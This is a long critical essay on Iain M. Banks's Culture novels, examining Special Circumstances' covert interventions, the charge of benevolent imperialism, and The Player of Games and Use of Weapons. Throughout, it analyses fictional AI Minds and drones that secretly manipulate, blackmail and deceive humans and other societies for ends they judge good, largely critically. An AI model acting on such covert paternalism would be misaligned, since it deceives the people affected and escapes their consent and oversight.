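# Special Circumstances and benevolent imperialism: the Culture's covert interventions, their critics, and AI that guides people in secret

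## What the Culture is and why it is called a benevolent empire

The Culture is a fictional interstellar society in ten science-fiction books by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1954–2013), from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). Its people have no money, no formal laws and no need to work. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats and make most of its large decisions. The Culture also interferes, often secretly, in the affairs of less advanced civilizations, because its members believe they can make those civilizations freer and less cruel. Most of the novels follow the people and machines who do this work, and readers disagree about whether it deserves admiration. Critics call this interference benevolent imperialism, meaning that one society dominates another and justifies the domination by the good it expects to do there.

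### A society in the care of machines

Banks set out the background in an essay, *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), which fellow novelist Ken MacLeod posted to an internet discussion group for him. In the fiction, seven or eight humanoid species founded the Culture about nine thousand years ago, when people living on ships and in space habitats banded together to stay independent of the states and companies they had come from. It now has some thirty trillion members. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that circle a star and can each house up to fifty billion people. Others live on ships, the largest of which carry millions, and few live on planets.

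Banks thought that life in space would weaken any government's control. A habitat that supplies its own needs is much harder to besiege than a rebellious town, and a ruler who destroys it loses whatever it produced. Automation removes the other usual reason for authority, because machines too simple to be conscious do the manufacturing and no person or thinking machine has to toil for another. Thanks to altered genes, the Culture's citizens normally live for three and a half to four centuries, can switch off pain, and have glands that release mood-changing drugs at will.

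Conscious machines count as citizens. A drone is a small mobile machine with roughly human intelligence or greater. A Mind is vastly more capable than any human and is to its ship what a brain is to a body. Norman points out in *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, a doctoral thesis on the series, that running the Culture from day to day takes only a fraction of the Minds' capacity. Minds have no practical need for a crew, and Banks describes the status of the humans and drones aboard a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

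In principle the citizens govern themselves by referendum. Anyone may propose a ballot on anything. If a question concerns only part of a habitat, anyone who can reasonably claim to be affected may vote, including machines. A supervising machine usually carries out the decision. Manners take the place of laws, and people stop inviting a rude neighbour to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and given a "slap-drone", a machine that follows the offender for life to prevent another killing. The ships and habitats voted on whether to fight the Idirans, the religious empire that is the Culture's enemy in *Consider Phlebas*. The minority that opposed the war declared itself neutral and split off, and much of it never rejoined.

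### How an intervention comes about

Contact is the small part of the Culture that finds, catalogues and studies other civilizations, and interacts with them if it thinks that prudent. Banks compares its place in the Culture to that of the armed forces in a peaceful country. In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2017) writes that Contact interferes as widely as it can so that the "good guys" win. He describes this as the opposite of the Prime Directive in *Star Trek*, which forbids the heroes to meddle with less developed worlds.

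Special Circumstances (SC) is Contact's secret branch for espionage, manipulation and regime change. In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks describes it as an elite within an elite, in a society that detests elitism, and as glamorous and slightly menacing. SC applies the Culture's basic beliefs more militantly than any other part of the society, yet it is also the part least like everyday life there.

An intervention usually begins with a Contact ship studying a society, often without the inhabitants' knowledge, while Minds judge whether interference would improve it. If the work is delicate or dirty, it goes to Special Circumstances. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs thinks the Minds judge mainly by how close the society already is to the Culture's own values. Jacobs (2009) writes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* that a civilization with a few hopeful features becomes a candidate for "mentoring",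 whether it likes it or not. As an example of this test, Heath points out that every society that develops thinking machines must decide whether to treat them as persons, and that Special Circumstances works to keep people who would deny them that status from taking power.

Sometimes the Culture nudges a society towards gentler government, and sometimes, according to the politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, it orchestrates coups and civil wars in the hope of better results later. At the end of *Matter* (2008), according to Jacobs, it sets up a sardonic and self-interested servant named Holse as a political leader in his own medieval society. The Culture's agents include humans, drones and Minds. Norman notes that Special Circumstances also sometimes hires mercenaries from other civilizations because its work is so controversial, and Banks adds that it finds uses for a few of the Culture's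 own misfits.

Much of this is covert intervention, meaning action to change a society or a person's choices while hiding the action, its author or its purpose. Inside the Culture, people affected by a decision can generally vote on it. When Contact decides to reform a planet, the inhabitants have far more at stake than anyone on an Orbital, but they get no vote and usually do not know about the decision.

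### Good works and statistics

Banks wrote the Culture's own defence into an appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, in the voice of a later historian. The defence starts from the Culture's practically unlimited energy and raw material, which meant it "had no need to colonise, exploit, or enslave". The Culture therefore has no motive for empire, if empire means taking land, labour or tribute.

The "urge not to feel useless" is the one desire that the Culture's humans and machines cannot satisfy from within it. The appendix therefore makes good works, meaning the work of Contact, the "sole justification" for the pleasant life they lead. This work includes interfering in the history of other societies, "overtly or covertly". The appendix also claims that Contact can show statistically that its techniques significantly improve the quality of life in the societies where it uses them, and that contact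 with a more advanced culture does not harm those societies as a whole.

Banks considered the statistics essential. In a 2010 email interview with the critic Jude Roberts, published after Banks's death (Roberts 2014), he said he invented the Culture because he had a ruthless soldier as a hero, Cheradenine Zakalwe of *Use of Weapons*, and wanted him to work for the good side. That side needed grounds for its "dirty but justified work". From the beginning, Banks said, the Culture had to be able to prove, not merely assert, that it was "generally doing the right thing", even when it interfered without permission.

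This is a better defence than most real empires have offered, since it makes the legitimacy of the enterprise depend on measured results. But it proves less than it appears to, because "generally" describes an average, and an average can rise while particular societies suffer catastrophes. Roberts raised this point, citing *Look to Windward*, in which a Culture intervention sets off a civil war, and asked whether the statistical approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks replied that nobody gets it right every time. He said the Culture admits the mistake and adds the lesson to its statistics, which makes later interventions more cautious. That is a sensible way to run a programme of interventions, but it does little for the society harmed by the mistake.

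Contact also measures the results of its own interventions, and Banks mentions no outside body that checks the figures. To know that an intervention helped, Contact must estimate what would have happened without it, which would require leaving some comparable societies alone. It must also decide what counts as a better life, and a measure designed by Culture minds will tend to give higher scores to societies that resemble the Culture.

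In his essay *Amputation of Destiny*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, calls it an unstable moral position to justify the Culture's comfort by its good works. He argues that either the life of the Culture's people is good enough to need no further justification, or somebody should change that life. Relieving suffering cannot supply a lasting purpose, because a successful rescuer runs out of people to rescue. And since the Minds could do Contact's work better and faster without human help, the work can hardly justify the human lives. His complaint concerns the effect on the Culture's citizens, but the arrangement also affects other societies, because a society that needs others to rescue has a reason to keep finding them.

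The Idiran war shows how strong that need is. According to the appendix, when the Idirans began to conquer weaker species, Contact could have stood aside only by giving up the one activity that let the Culture's people enjoy themselves with a clear conscience. The Culture fought, and the war led to 851.4 billion casualties and the loss of more than 91 million ships. Heath reads it as a collision between two missionary societies, each of which would have lost its sense of purpose if the other had won. Jacobs writes that the Culture destroyed fifty-three planets and half a dozen stars, but the appendix lists these as total losses in the war and does not attribute them to either side.

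### What Banks said about his creation

Banks openly sympathized with the Culture. When CNN asked whether he would like to live there, he answered "Good grief yes" and called it his "secular heaven". He told Roberts that he had begun by trying very hard to present the opposite view in *Consider Phlebas*, whose hero fights for the Idirans and despises the Culture, but he conceded, "let's face it; La Culture: c'est moi." He doubted that human beings could ever build such a place, and he told *Wired* in 1996 that the Culture's people were too nice.

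Banks had considered the Culture's resemblance to a colonial power. His 1994 essay says that the Culture does not encourage immigration because that "looks too much like a disguised form of colonialism". It also says that Contact prefers to help other civilizations develop their own potential, without drawing away their most talented people or turning those civilizations into miniature Cultures. In the interview with Roberts, he compared the Culture, at its worst, to the lady of the manor who carries a basket of bread and sweets to the villagers. He thought this was better than nothing, and he saw an important difference in that the lady's husband may have helped make the villagers poor, whereas the Culture did nothing to create the misery it tries to relieve.

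That answers the charge of exploitation, which is the worst thing about most historical empires. It doesn't answer the charge of domination, because an outsider doesn't gain the right to run a society just by having had no part in causing its troubles.

Banks's views on real wars do not settle what he thought of intervention in general. He opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq so strongly that he cut up his passport and posted it to the prime minister, Tony Blair. According to MacLeod, whom Norman quotes, he opposed every war that Britain fought in his lifetime except NATO's campaign over Kosovo, which its supporters defended on humanitarian grounds. His position seems close to the view that interference is sometimes right but that existing governments are unfit to attempt it.

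### Empire or critical utopia

The critic William Hardesty applied the phrase "benevolent imperialism" to the Culture in an essay on *Use of Weapons*, and Sherryl Vint later examined empire through *Look to Windward*. Outside academia, Dynamic Subspace's blog review *Iain M. Bank’s Use of Weapons* (2007) traces the Culture to American meddling after the Second World War and to the "white man's burden" of British history, the belief that Europeans had a duty to civilize the peoples they ruled.

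Jacobs, writing in 2009, found the Culture's nearest match in the foreign policy of George W. Bush, who also wanted to spread a good system and was willing to use force to do it. He calls the Culture "neoconservatism on the greatest imaginable scale". Banks despised Bush, and Jacobs sees no contradiction in that, because Bush is not a Mind and American democracy is not the Culture. If the Minds know better than anyone else what is good for people, their paternalism may be justified. But Jacobs observes that the Minds of Special Circumstances are surprised fairly often. He suggests that they manage the Culture's own citizens well because those citizens speak their language and use their drugs, and that they have much less power over strangers. If he is right, the Minds' success with their own citizens is poor evidence that they can manage other societies.

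Heath's version of the charge would hold even if the Minds made no mistakes. He argues that cultures once competed by organizing food, defence and cooperation, but technology has solved those problems for everyone in Banks's world, so cultures now compete only in their ability to spread. People who can have or become anything also lose the constraints that used to give their choices meaning, and bringing freedom to others is one way to recover a purpose. Converting its neighbours therefore helps a society spread and keeps its own members satisfied. People inside the Culture see Contact as making sure that justice prevails, while an outsider would see the Culture copying itself. Heath likens it to the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that forcibly absorbs every people it meets, and he cites Tsoldrin Beychae, a politician in *Use of Weapons*, who warns that the Culture "may not be as disinterested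 as you imagine".

This is hard to reconcile with Banks's statement that Contact avoids making miniature Cultures, and with the Culture's coolness towards immigrants. Heath can reply that intentions don't matter, since people who sincerely believe they are doing right make the best missionaries. But any moral movement that succeeds spreads its own values, as the campaign to abolish slavery did, so spreading values cannot by itself count against the Culture. To support the charge, critics need evidence that Contact intervenes where it suits the Culture and that the people concerned would have been better off without the intervention.

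Other readers take the evidence for empire as part of the books' design. Much in the novels fits the idea of a critical utopia, a work that presents an attractive society together with its faults, so that the reader can want the society and still argue with it. The first novel begins the series with an enemy's view of the Culture. In *Use of Weapons*, the SC agent Diziet Sma says that her organization deals in "the moral equivalent of black holes", where ordinary rules of right and wrong break down. When Zakalwe objects that this might be just a good excuse for bad behaviour, she concedes that it might. Jacobs, despite his suspicion, reads the series in a similar way. He takes his title from the tagline of an early edition of Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, a novel about a flawed anarchist society. He also compares Special Circumstances to the suffering child in her story "The Ones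 Who Walk Away from Omelas", on whose misery the happiness of a whole city depends.

Norman found that critics had mostly defined the Culture as a kind of utopia or a kind of empire, and he argues against the second label. He describes the Culture as a way of life and a continuing process of improvement, and argues that its constant self-examination keeps it from becoming an empire. His case is strongest where the books show citizens who dissent, split away or admit a disaster. It is weaker on secret operations, because people can't examine what they don't know about.

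The two readings are compatible up to a point. A novelist can love the society he invented, give it faults deliberately, and still be describing an empire. Technology executives who admire the Culture and readers who find it sinister are often responding to the same passages.

### The people affected, and five objections

The Culture's "victims" or "beneficiaries" include people in very different positions. Members of other civilizations are the obvious targets. They never joined the Culture and cannot leave its reach, and Contact does not ask their permission. Recruited agents, such as Zakalwe, agree to their missions, but Special Circumstances decides how much to tell them, so they may not understand what they are agreeing to. The Culture's own citizens can vote and may leave whenever they like, but they depend on the Minds for almost everything they know. They also speak Marain, a language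 that, as Jacobs stresses, Minds designed to shape its users' thinking. All of these people can be manipulated, which here means influenced by deception or by bypassing their judgement, whatever the aim.

Five objections recur in arguments about the Culture. A bad intervention often invites several at once, so they are easy to confuse, but each can be valid when the others are not.

The *objection from consent* is that the people affected never agreed to be changed. Suppose a man sells his elderly mother's house and moves her to a better flat near his own. He tells her everything and gains nothing from the move. She can still complain that it was her house and her decision. Statistics showing that other mothers are happy in such flats would not answer her complaint.

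The *objection from secrecy* is that people cannot contest or correct someone's influence over them if they do not know about it. For example, if a café owner secretly switches to decaffeinated coffee so that her customers will sleep better, some of them get withdrawal headaches and blame the weather. If she had put up a sign, they would have told her about the headaches within a day or gone elsewhere.

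The *objection from knowledge* is that the intervener may misjudge the society and do great harm, as a kind neighbour who waters a cactus every morning will kill it. This is the only objection that Contact's statistics address directly, and better information can in principle remove it.

The *objection from accountability* is that nobody outside the intervening group can check, stop or punish it. A club treasurer who audits his own accounts may be honest, and the members may know that he runs the finances and have voted for him, but they would have no way to find out if he began to steal. Contact's proof of its own good record has the same weakness.

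Finally, the *objection from self-interest* is that the intervener's good works also spread its own way of life or serve its own needs. A financial adviser who earns a commission on a pension may recommend it because it is the best on the market, but her client would still be wise to ask for a second opinion. The Culture gains no money or territory from its interventions, but by its own account it needs the work to feel that it deserves its comforts, so it has a reason to see a need for help where a disinterested observer might not.

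## The Player of Games: a player sent to bring down an empire

In *The Player of Games* (1988), the second Culture novel, Special Circumstances brings down the Empire of Azad, a cruel interstellar state, by recruiting a man to play a board game there. The empire deserves little sympathy and the Culture sends no fleet, so this is about the most favourable case for covert intervention in the series. The critic Abigail Nussbaum, in *The Player of Games by Iain M. Banks* (2010), judged that no other Culture novel she had read was so firmly on the Culture's side. Objections that are convincing even in this case probably apply to the Culture's other interventions too.

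### How Special Circumstances got its player

Jernau Morat Gurgeh, the Culture's most celebrated player of board games, is bored. He wants to win things that matter, but in a society without money or property nobody can lose much at a game. When he complains about this to his old friend Chamlis, a drone, it asks whether he would really enjoy losing his house and his children and then blowing his brains out. Norman points out that this taste for possession makes him odd by Culture standards. His friend Yay refuses to sleep with him because she feels he wants to take her "like a piece, like an area" on a board.

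Special Circumstances asks Gurgeh about going on a long journey, and he does not agree to go. Chamlis, who has dealt with SC before, warns him that its Minds are devious gamblers who are used to winning. Gurgeh has meanwhile befriended Mawhrin-Skel, an aggrieved drone that SC designed as a military machine and then reportedly threw out because its personality had developed badly. Mawhrin-Skel offers to help him cheat in a match against a gifted young opponent, so that he can win in a perfect style that nobody in the Culture has ever managed. He accepts, but still doesn't achieve the perfect win.

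The drone, Mawhrin-Skel, has recorded everything. It threatens to expose Gurgeh unless he takes the job and persuades SC to take the drone back in return. Reputation is one of the few things a Culture citizen can lose for good, so Gurgeh gives in.

### The game that ranks an empire

The voyage to the Small Magellanic Cloud takes two years, and the ship spends them teaching Gurgeh the game. He sleeps with some of the pieces in his hand because they are alive and respond to handling. A second drone, Flere-Imsaho, accompanies him.

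The game and the empire are both called Azad, a word for any complex system. About every six years, some twelve thousand players enter the main tournament. Their placings decide their careers, and the winner becomes emperor. Gualeni (2021) stresses in *Fictional Games and Utopia* that the players also argue through their moves, because the results settle which economic theory, religious creeds and policies the empire will follow.

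Anyone can in theory rise this way, but the ruling class gives its own children the best teaching and uses sterilisation, local famines and mass deportation to hold down the intelligence of everyone else. Azadians have three sexes, and the dominant one, the apex, has bred males to fight and females to be docile. One of the few female players tells Gurgeh that the supposedly random draw never puts two females in the same group of ten, which leaves nine opponents free to gang up on her. The tournament mostly confirms the people already in power and lets them claim they earned their positions.

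Gurgeh enters as a guest who cannot win any rank. Kara.Reviews' *The Player of Games* notes that Contact tells him both sides expect him to lose quickly. But he keeps winning. Opponents make pacts against him, and officials try bribery, a sexual trap, slander in the press and murder.

A senior judge then adds a physical wager to the game, with castration for the loser. Culture medicine could regrow whatever Gurgeh lost, but the judge's injury would be permanent. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, Gurgeh seriously considers forfeiting to spare his opponent. He is already close to losing and fairly calm about it.

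At this point Flere-Imsaho takes Gurgeh through the capital at night, a walk that Rotella (2024), in *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (4)*, calls a crucial scene. He sees people dying in gutters, starving women selling themselves, and gangs beating members of minorities while a crowd looks on. The drone also shows him television channels that the empire reserves for high-ranking people. The most exclusive channels broadcast torture and murder live, with children among the victims. Gurgeh goes back to the board, wins, and lets the judge suffer the forfeit.

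By now the game is changing him. He speaks and thinks in Eächic, the empire's language, and Flere-Imsaho notices a new callousness in his play. Unrest is growing in the capital, so officials want to hide his success from the public. He grudgingly agrees to give an interview in which he withdraws and claims that the game is too much for him. From then on the public watches staged matches, while the real final takes place before a small elite audience.

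### The last match

Gurgeh plays the emperor, Nicosar, in the final on Echronedal, a planet where a wall of fire endlessly circles a single continent. The match is due to end as the flames reach the castle. During play, Gurgeh realizes that he has been arranging his pieces like the Culture, without any obvious hierarchy. *Making and Playing Azad at Loncon 3*, a chapter on designing playable versions of the game, quotes his description of the match as "a song, a dance, a perfect poem".

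Nicosar is disgusted and tells Gurgeh that he treats a battle "like some filthy dance". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has cited the match as a sign that the Culture's values can win even in a hostile setting, though a novelist can make either side win.

As defeat approaches, Nicosar plays cards that stand for fire, and his men wreck the castle's fire defences and start a real one. He orders his guards to kill everyone in the room and attacks Gurgeh with a sword. The drone Flere-Imsaho, which had seemed harmless, turns out to be a military machine. Nicosar dies when a shot from his own weapon rebounds off the drone, which later refuses to say whether it intended this.

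Gurgeh learns only now why he was sent. Horová's *The State at Play* (2022) gives the fullest account of the drone's explanation. On the night before the final session, the drone told Nicosar that Gurgeh really was playing for the Culture, and that if the emperor lost, the Culture would take over the empire by force. Horová reads the threat as a way to make Nicosar abandon the rules, discredit the game and so destroy the empire from within. The Culture did not invade. When Gurgeh later asked a ship how the Culture had sorted the empire out, the ship replied that the empire had fallen apart on its own.

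The emperor therefore began the last session having been told more than his opponent, though what he had been told may have been false. According to Nussbaum, the Culture had already decided against toppling the empire from outside, because a war would kill many people and leave the survivors hating their conquerors more than their old oppressors. If it had not changed its mind, the threat was a bluff, and SC deceived Nicosar while appearing to be frank with him.

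Because of the staged broadcasts, ordinary Azadians believed that the foreigner had lost. That doesn't fit the natural description of the plan, in which a foreigner's victory would prove to the Azadians that their game was not sacred. The emperor and much of the ruling class died on Echronedal, so the empire's collapse probably owed at least as much to that massacre as to the result of the game.

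### What the narrator had been hiding

The final pages also reveal to the reader that the narrator is Flere-Imsaho, and that Flere-Imsaho and Mawhrin-Skel are the same drone. Mawhrin-Skel's expulsion from SC and demand for reinstatement were a cover story. The drone that trapped Gurgeh at home then travelled with him as his guide and protector, and he never finds out.

Norman points out that this narrator is hard to trust and suggests a possible double bluff, in which the rogue drone was real and invented the respectable one to get back into SC. Nothing in the drone's story rules this out. It would affect who ordered the blackmail but make little difference to Gurgeh, since the same drone deceives him either way. On the simpler reading, the four parties knew the following at each stage.

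| Stage | Gurgeh | Emperor Nicosar | Azadian public | Special Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating and blackmail | Thinks an expelled drone has trapped him for its own ends | Plays no part | Play no part | Runs the drone that traps him |
| Journey and early rounds | Thinks he is a guest whom everyone expects to lose | Has a foreign guest in his tournament | Hear about an alien curiosity, often in slanders | Wants him to reach the emperor |
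| Night walk and secret channels | Sees real cruelties, but not why the drone shows them | Plays no part | Live with the street violence, but mostly cannot watch the channels | Uses the sights to keep him in the match |
| Final | Knows the broadcasts are fake, but not what is at stake | Hears that defeat will mean a takeover | Believe Gurgeh has withdrawn | Has set the stakes itself |
| Aftermath | Learns of the plot, but not who blackmailed him | Is dead | See the empire fall apart | Keeps the drone's secret |

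### The wrong done to Gurgeh

Gurgeh chose to cheat, and he agreed to the journey, but he agreed under blackmail. The blackmailer worked for the organization that wanted him to go, and had tempted him to cheat and then used the evidence against him.

He also agreed only to play in a tournament, but SC was using him to overthrow a government. Kara.Reviews rightly observes that he knows he is being manipulated and just isn't sure how or why, but he could suspect manipulation without consenting to this plan.

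The night walk is a harder case, because everything Gurgeh saw was real. It was still manipulation, because he didn't know that his victories could bring down the empire. For all he knew, beating the judge would maim one person and help nobody in the slums. If SC had told him its aim, the walk would have given him a reason to play on, but without that knowledge it could only make him angry enough to do so.

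Horová thinks the plan could have worked only if Gurgeh did not know about it. That is plausible for part of the plan, since a player who knew that an empire depended on his next move might have frozen. But SC never asked him whether he would help to overthrow Azad, so nobody knows what he would have said. The argument also doesn't justify keeping his blackmailer's identity from him after the mission. Once the empire had fallen, telling him could no longer endanger the plan and could only have given him grounds for a complaint against SC.

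Gurgeh arguably gained from the journey. Nussbaum reads the novel as the story of a man who loses his identity as a Culture citizen and then finds it where he least expected to. Norman compares the mission to a descent into the underworld, after which Gurgeh can appreciate his home. He is no longer bored, and a commenter on Nussbaum's review notes that even Yay accepts him at the end.

These would be real benefits, though Gurgeh also came back injured, having maimed an opponent. They do not make his choice any less forced. The evidence for them is also poor. It comes mainly from the drone that manipulated him, which narrates the story and admits that where it did not know what was in his mind, it has "not hesitated to make it up".

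### The wrong done to the Azadians

Nicosar had no right to rule as he did, so his refusal to give up the throne matters little. His subjects' wishes matter more. Nobody asked them whether they wanted the empire or whether they wanted it gone, but the people Gurgeh passed in the gutters would quite likely have voted for its fall.

It is much less certain that they would have voted for a fall with no plan for what came next. Horová finds the ship's reply that the Culture "didn't even bother" chilling, and she asks whether the Azadians benefited in any real sense. Gurgeh doesn't tell his friends who took power, whether food still reached the cities, or how many people died. If Contact's good record rests on statistics, it would need that information about Azad. An empire that loses its government overnight may become kinder or may split among its generals, and in a later novel the Culture's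 intervention on the planet Chel ends in civil war.

The people in the hall on Echronedal have a more direct complaint. If Horová is right, SC wanted Nicosar to lose control of himself, and when he did, he ordered a massacre. Nicosar gave the order, but SC chose to provoke an absolute ruler in a room full of people, with one armed drone there to protect SC's player. Many of the spectators had presumably done terrible things, but no court had tried them.

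Ordinary Azadians were also deceived both by their rulers, who faked the tournament with Gurgeh's help, and by SC, which hid its reason for being there. They could therefore neither object to SC's plan nor learn from it. If they came to believe that a bad emperor and an unlucky fire had ruined a sound system, they might well rebuild it and bring back the game.

### The case for the operation

The defence starts with the nature of the empire. Azadians are proud of having abolished slavery, but Flere-Imsaho explains to Gurgeh that people there still own one another in other ways. Soldiers obey on pain of death, females sell their bodies through marriage contracts, and the poor sell their labour to whoever can pay. Torture is an ordinary legal punishment. At a private party, musicians play a flute made from a female's thigh bone, removed without anaesthetic. The empire also conquers neighbouring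 species, and no vote among Azadians could cancel those species' claim to protection.

Azad's subjects have no lawful way to change any of this. The game is the only route to power, and Walton (2021), in *Forceful and Fuzzy Games in the Novels of Iain [M.] Banks*, points out that Azadians can hardly conceive of a political argument as strong or weak except as a move within it. Nussbaum adds that the game changes those who succeed at it. To win, a player must prefer force to diplomacy and possession to sharing, and these values grow more attractive with success, as they did even for Gurgeh, who comes from a utopia. A reformer would therefore either lose or give up on reform. This somewhat weakens the objection to the Culture's secrecy, because Azad's subjects could not contest even the influences they knew about.

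The method was also restrained by the standards of regime change. SC used one player and his escort where another power might have sent an army, and Gurgeh won under the empire's own rules against people who were cheating. Nussbaum also approves of the method because the Culture avoided conquest and so did not become a colonial power. Horová suspects the Culture was protecting its own supremacy. She cites the drone's boast that the empire would find out what "mean" really is if it ever tried to interfere with the Culture. But a threat to retaliate is weak evidence of a wish to dominate.

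Gualeni offers a different kind of defence in reply to the critic Dalene Labuschagne, who argues that the Culture subtly limits the free will of its neighbours. In his view, the Minds are fallible gamblers, so their interventions leave the future open, and the uncertainty of the game shows that even the worst regime can change from within. But this would be little comfort to the Azadians, because the Minds were risking the Azadians' future without their consent. The change also didn't really come from within, since it required a foreign player tutored by a starship and guarded by a war machine.

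What remains of the defence justifies bringing the empire down, and probably justifies hiding the plan from Nicosar for as long as SC did. It does not show that SC had to blackmail Gurgeh, or that it had to leave the Azadians without help or an explanation.

### Whether an open challenge could have worked

An open challenge would very likely have failed, because it depended on the rulers' cooperation. If the Culture had announced at the start that a win by its player would prove their claim to merit false, they would have had every reason to keep him out of the tournament. Even when they thought him merely an embarrassing guest, they tried to bribe him, disgrace him and kill him. They also controlled what the public saw, and reported his string of victories as a defeat.

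However, the officials hid Gurgeh's wins because they feared unrest, which suggests they expected ordinary Azadians to draw political conclusions from the truth. Flere-Imsaho could pick up the elite's restricted channels, and the Culture could presumably have broadcast both those channels and the real matches to the whole empire, then left the Azadians to decide what to do about their government. This might have led to a bloody crackdown. Or, if Walton is right about how Azadians think, criticism from outside the game might have meant nothing to many of them. But SC did not try it, so the claim that secrecy was the only way remains unproven.

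Whether to tell Gurgeh is a simpler question, because SC could have explained the whole plan to him on the two-year voyage and still hidden it from the empire.

### Azad as a picture of our own world

Several readers recognize their own societies in Azad. Norman treats it as a portrait of capitalism, and of Margaret Thatcher's Britain in particular. On one of Gurgeh's tours, a drone tells him that a shantytown supplies the city's surplus labour and that an unfair property tax drove its residents off the land. Norman reads this as a description of the poor edges of Western cities by someone who finds them bizarre. He also likens the game to a free market, in which gambling determines how everyone else will live. The dates only partly support the Thatcher reading, because Banks drafted the novel in 1979, the year she took office. Any allusion to her later policies, such as the financial deregulation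 of 1986 that Norman mentions, must come from Banks's revisions.

A commenter under Nussbaum's review explains that the satire works because aliens with three sexes and a government based on a board game seem safely remote. Readers happily join the drone in condemning them, then notice that they have been condemning racism, inequality and war at home. The narrator hints at this when it says that its pronoun for the apices depends on which sex dominates the reader's civilization.

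This helps to explain why the Culture comes off so well. In a satire of this sort, the good society is the standard for judging the bad one, and doubts about it would weaken the comparison. The same commenter thinks that in the later novels the Culture itself often stands for us and our liberal wars, which would explain why those books are harder on it. But the satire also means that Banks built Azad to be condemned. Nussbaum, who regretted the lack of his usual ambivalence, says that he works very hard to make Azad cruel and off-putting. That makes it a poor guide to intervention in societies that are merely unjust.

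Another commenter said that the last pages changed how they saw the slum scene. The drone chose those sights to influence Gurgeh, and as narrator it chose them again for the reader, which made the commenter wonder how carefully it had picked its examples. Nussbaum replied that the novel emphasizes Azad's crimes over SC's manipulation. That is a fair description of the book, and a narrator who works for SC could be expected to tell the story that way.

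If Azad is a picture of our world, the reader's counterpart is someone in the capital rather than Gurgeh, watching a fake match on television while visitors from a better society decide what will happen to the government. A reader who cheers the fall of Azad but would resent the same treatment at home needs to explain the difference. One possible answer is the scale of Azad's cruelty. A better one, for readers in a democracy, is that they can vote out their own government.

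## Use of Weapons and The State of the Art: acting through a mercenary, and leaving Earth alone

Diziet Sma, the SC agent who compared her organization's work to a moral black hole, appears in two stories by Banks. In the novella *The State of the Art* (1989), she visits Earth in 1977 as a member of Contact and argues unsuccessfully that the Culture should help. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), set more than a century later, she works for Special Circumstances and sends a damaged soldier to fight in other people's wars. Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism 4* points out that the novella is presented as Sma's account of how she came to leave Contact for SC, written shortly after the events of the novel. She therefore describes the Culture's refusal to help Earth just after seeing at close range what its help can involve.

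### The soldier and his employers

Cheradenine Zakalwe grew up outside the Culture, on a planet with a long history of war. He is useful to the Culture because he is a brilliant tactician who tends to solve problems by force, which most of its own people can't do. *"Use of Weapons" by Iain M. Banks* (2008), a review on a personal blog, observes that the Culture's citizens are so contented that they must recruit people maladjusted enough to enforce their ideals. It adds that Zakalwe needs to believe he is a force for good.

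The novel follows Zakalwe's latest mission in chapters that run forwards. These alternate with chapters numbered in descending Roman numerals, which go back through his earlier jobs to his childhood. In the forward chapters, Sma and a drone named Skaffen-Amtiskaw track him down because war threatens a cluster of inhabited star systems. SC thinks Tsoldrin Beychae, the elderly politician who doubts that the Culture is disinterested, could prevent the war, and Zakalwe's job is to get him out of retirement.

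SC tells Zakalwe whom to help and roughly why, but often not the larger plan. SFBook's *Use of Weapons* describes him as fighting sometimes for the winning side and sometimes for the losing side, but always for the one he thinks is good. Near the end of the novel, he takes charge of a religious state's failing army and starts to win. Sma then tells him to stop, because SC's plans for the cluster require that side to lose. The soldiers who died in his successful attacks had trusted an adviser whose employers did not want them to succeed. Dynamic Subspace notes that people in the Culture follow "agreed upon objectives" instead of "orders", but Zakalwe could not agree to this objective because nobody had told him about it.

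Over the years, SC has paid Zakalwe with money and a treatment that stops him ageing. When captors on one planet cut off his head, the Culture grew him a new body, and Skaffen-Amtiskaw gave him a hat as a get-well present. For the Beychae mission, he asks to be told where a woman named Livueta is.

Zakalwe has also tried to reform governments on his own, without SC. He gave one dictator an anti-ageing treatment in return for a promise to rule less cruelly, and killed the man when he broke that promise. Norman writes that Zakalwe exploits his position to pursue personal vendettas. SC had taught a violent man to reform foreign governments in secret, and it could not make him stop when his contract ended.

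### What his past reveals

The backward chapters lead to a country house where a boy named Cheradenine Zakalwe lives with his sisters, Livueta and Darckense. A fourth child, Elethiomel, lives with them because his father is in prison for treason. As adults, Cheradenine and Elethiomel command opposing armies in a civil war. Elethiomel takes Darckense hostage, has her killed, has a chair made from her bones and skin, and sends it to her brother.

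At the end of the forward chapters, SC brings its badly wounded agent to Livueta. She rejects him and reveals that he is Elethiomel. The real Zakalwe killed himself during the war, and Elethiomel, the murderer, took his name.

SC rewards its agent by leading him to Livueta, whose sister he murdered, and nobody asks her whether she wants to be found. Her consent matters as much as anyone's in the cluster, though she has no part in its politics and SC's plans include her only as a way to reward him.

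Sma learns the truth from Livueta, and the novel leaves it unclear whether any Mind already knew. If one did, SC employed a war criminal for generations and hid his crime from Sma, who gave him his orders. If none did, SC failed to discover who its own soldier was, even though it claims to predict the fate of whole civilizations. Both possibilities damage SC's reputation, but I would judge them differently. The first concerns its honesty, and the second is evidence about its competence, on which the case for intervention depends.

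The title *Use of Weapons* fits both of the novel's stories. Elethiomel won his battles by treating anything within reach as a weapon, including a woman who loved him. SC hires him for that readiness and uses him as a weapon too, though it heals him when he is hurt, while he made the woman into a chair. SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M* describes the novel as being about the Culture's guilt over manipulating people who still live with scarcity, and finds no easy answers in Sma's dealings with her mercenary.

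### Hardesty's counter-story

In *Mercenaries and Special Circumstances* (1999), the critic William Hardesty applies the phrase "benevolent imperialism" to the Culture. He argues that *Use of Weapons* tells a counter-story to the master narrative of benevolent imperialism. A master narrative is the story a society uses to explain and excuse what it does. In its own master narrative, the Culture claims that it does good works and has the statistics to prove it.

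The novel's structure supports him. The forward chapters alone would make a fairly ordinary adventure, in which a tough agent extracts an old statesman and may save millions of lives. The backward chapters keep interrupting it with earlier wars, wounds and failures, and end with the chair. Red Train Blog notes that the last chapters concentrate on Zakalwe and leave the fate of the cluster ambiguous. Readers learn in detail what became of him but not for certain whether the mission succeeded, whereas Contact's reports would presumably focus on the mission.

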